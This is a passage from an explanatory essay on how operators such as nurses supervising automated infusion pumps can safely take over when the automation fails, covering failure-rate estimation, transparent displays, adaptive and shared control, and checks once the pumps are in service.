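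Running the machine for longer narrows the range slowly. If it runs for T hours without failing, the highest failure rate consistent with that record, at 95 per cent confidence, is about 3/T per hour. A trial of 3,000 hours without a failure is therefore still consistent with one failure in 1,000 hours. Ruling out a rate worse than one in 100,000 hours takes 300,000 hours without a failure, which 40 pumps running day and night would accumulate in about ten months.

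The takeover rates are also uncertain, so a designer should repeat the calculation using both ends of each rate's confidence interval. If the preferred level of automation stays the same, more testing would not change the decision. If it changes, the designer can see which rate is worth measuring more precisely.

An expected-value comparison can also hide who benefits and who is harmed. The hospital gains the nurses' time, while the patient suffers the failed takeover. The hospital should therefore apply the limit on failed takeovers first, as in the rules for acceptable risk at reactors, and use expected value only to choose among the levels that meet it. A hospital that wants to relax its limit because a pump saves lives in routine use should say so openly and report how many.

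### Displays that show what the automation is doing

A person who already knows what the machine has been doing needs less time to take over. Human-factors researchers call a display transparent if it provides this knowledge. In some other fields, the word describes technology that users do not notice. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) cites emails between developers and the regulator showing that MCAS on the 737 MAX was deliberately designed to go unnoticed.

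*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three full-scope nuclear simulator experiments that tested transparent displays on licensed crews. In the first two, the displays showed the activity of automation that worked on individual parts of the plant, such as controllers and protective interlocks, and the crews performed better with them. In the third, the automation carried out whole procedures and separate displays represented it as an agent, but the benefit did not appear.

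The third experiment changed both the kind of automation and the kind of display, so it does not show which change removed the benefit. A controller's activity may be easier to display, since a valve position and a target value explain most of it. An agent working through a procedure has a plan, a history and reasons, which a crew must find time to read. A company should therefore not assume that a running commentary from an AI agent will prepare its engineers to take over.

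An air traffic control experiment gives more encouraging evidence about decision aids. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) describes how 48 people with air traffic control experience used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. After several blocks of correct advice, the aid recommended a manoeuvre that would have sent an aircraft into the path of another. Half the participants had an extra display showing the traffic from the side, which made differences in altitude visible. They did slightly better than the others in routine work and much better when the aid first failed.

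This was a true surprise test, in which the aid kept working but gave bad advice. The side view showed the traffic rather than the aid's reasoning, so it probably helped by letting controllers check the advice against the facts. This is a reason to display the underlying data as well as an explanation. Wickens notes that the experiment did not include a failure of less advanced automation, so it could not show whether the display removes the extra harm that comes with a higher degree of automation.

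Results elsewhere are mixed. Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* describes a pooled analysis of ten studies that did not show that transparency improves task performance on average. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe reviewed tests of the leading design model for transparent agents and called it "premature" to accept the model as validated, partly because different researchers had built quite different displays from it.

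Some of the disagreement about transparency may come from differences between people. *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025) found that transparency made people use automation more accurately only if they were good at controlling their attention. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, people supervising uncrewed vehicles judged advice more accurately and quickly with a more transparent display. But *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023) found that transparency didn't improve accuracy and that people checked the automation less. Less checking saves time while the automation is right, but after a silent failure it could delay the takeover that the display was meant to speed up.

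### Automation that adapts to the operator

Adaptive automation changes its level during the work. It might take over more when a nurse is busy and hand tasks back when the ward is quiet, so that the nurse keeps practising. If the person decides when to change the level, researchers call the automation adaptable.

*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) pooled 35 studies of both kinds. On measures of safety and failure management, people with changing levels of automation did about 0.30 standard deviations better than people with a fixed level (confidence interval 0.05 to 0.55). If one person were picked at random from each group, the one with adaptive automation would do better about 58 per cent of the time. The reduction in workload was larger, at about 0.50 standard deviations.

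The safety result does not show that adaptive automation makes takeovers safer, because it combines responses to failures with tests of situation awareness, and the comparison groups include people who worked by hand as well as people who used fixed automation. Johnson gives only approximate figures. None of the studies measured long-term skill, and the two that tested people working by hand afterwards had conflicting results.

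The benefits of changing the level of automation seem to depend on what triggers the change. Johnson found the largest benefits when the system responded to the operator's condition, such as a high workload, and the smallest when it responded to poor performance. In some experiments, switching after mistakes made people more tired and anxious. But the operator's condition is difficult to detect, as the students' inconsistent ratings in the air traffic experiments showed. An event such as a sensor fault is easier to detect, and everyone can learn the same rule for it.

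Every change in the level of automation is also a small handover of tasks between the pump and the nurse. A nurse who does not know which tasks the pump has just returned may wait for the pump to do them. A hospital that wants adaptive pumps should test how nurses respond to failures just before and after a change, when confusion is most likely.

### Sharing control

Shared control aims to keep the person in the loop throughout. De Winter and colleagues describe an experiment by Flemisch and colleagues in which a sensor failed silently just before a bend. Drivers who had been steering with the automation kept the car in its lane, while all those who had left the steering to it went off the road.

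The benefit in normal driving is much smaller. In one simulator study, shared steering reduced the average distance from the centre of a narrow lane from 8.7 to 7.4 centimetres. Drivers also went faster with it, at 113 km/h instead of 106, although reducing the guidance at high speed prevented this. Drivers with their hands on the wheel may still be thinking about something else. De Winter and colleagues also have little evidence on what happens after long use.

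Another approach is to share control only during the takeover. In *Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy*, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2021) had 32 drivers take over in a simulator shortly before the car ahead braked hard. In some takeovers the driver had full control, and in others the car gave equal weight to the driver's inputs and those of a model based on an expert driver. Sharing control kept drivers further from a collision on average, but they generally braked later, and two other measures of danger did not improve significantly.

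In the most urgent takeovers, where the request came at the same moment as the braking, several drivers crashed with shared control. Sharing may not have caused all of these crashes. Only one of the 32 drivers came more than 0.2 seconds closer to a collision when sharing control than with full control, so the others who crashed had probably come very close to crashing with full control too. Sharing control improved the average result, but it did not protect the drivers most at risk.

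Petermeijer, the last contributor to the debate, recommends traded control where the surroundings are simple, warnings can come early and the vehicle can bring itself to safety. He recommends shared control where designers cannot define the machine's limits well enough for it to give an early warning. He presents the comparison as hypothetical, but it suggests that restricting where the automation runs is another way to give drivers more time to take over. Mercedes-Benz's level 3 system of 2021 worked only on certain motorway sections at up to 60 km/h, where it could give ten seconds' notice.

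The evidence for these remedies isn't strong enough for a designer to subtract a standard amount from the failure rate for any of them. Each is worth building into another version and testing.

### Checks in service

After the hospital starts using the pump, it needs records that show whether the assumptions behind the test still hold:

- hours run at each level of automation, and the software version
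- every failure, including silent ones that staff discovered later
- when the trouble began, when someone noticed it, when they first acted and when the patient was safe
- how many pumps the nurse was supervising, and when the nurse last practised by hand
- false alarms, and occasions when a nurse switched the automation off.

Staff impressions cannot replace these records. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* reanalysed an experiment in which 60 people used an aid that could become 5 or 10 per cent less reliable without warning. People were more likely to report a problem when the loss was larger or they had watched for longer. They were less likely to report a small loss when the aid started at 90 per cent reliability than when it started at 75 per cent. Even a computer given every correct answer would need about 250 cases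 to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 90 to 85 per cent, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm.

Records from many machines can also resolve the uncertainty about the failure rate in the expected-value calculation. Forty pumps running continuously accumulate about 29,000 hours in a month. The hospital should see about three failures in that time if the rate is one in 10,000 hours, and about 29 if it is one in 1,000. If it planned for the lower rate and that rate is correct, it would see eight or more failures in a month only about 1 per cent of the time.

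The hospital should decide in advance which changes require a new measurement, because after a change everyone has an interest in calling it minor:

| What has changed | What to do |
|---|---|
| The software makes different decisions or fails in a different way | Repeat the surprise test |
| The display or alarms are different | Measure again how long nurses take to notice and understand a failure |
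| Each nurse supervises more pumps | Repeat the surprise test at the new workload |
| A failure occurs that the test left out | Lower the level until a test includes it |
| Nurses take longer to take over, or practice is overdue | Repeat the test of manual skill |
| The pump fails more often than expected | Recalculate the cost, using the existing takeover results |

Takeover times and early warning signs can prompt a check sooner than failed takeovers can. Failed takeovers are a poor trigger because each one may injure a patient, and a few can occur by chance. If the true failure rate is 1 per cent, there is still about a 9 per cent chance of two or more failures in 50 takeovers.

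The nurse on duty should be able to lower the level of automation without asking permission, since a manager may be asleep or want to avoid the extra work. Johnson's review offers some support for this, citing experiments in which people under stress worked more actively when they controlled the level themselves. Raising the level again should require the test results and the approval of someone who does not gain from the time the pump saves.

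Lowering the level also hands work back to people, and doing so during a problem can make it worse, as it did when the captain of China Airlines flight 006 disconnected the autopilot. A nurse who lowers the level on four pumps at once could have four patients who all need new rates. The hospital's rule should therefore let the nurse call for extra staff when lowering the level, and should have the nurse change one pump at a time unless the automation itself is causing harm.
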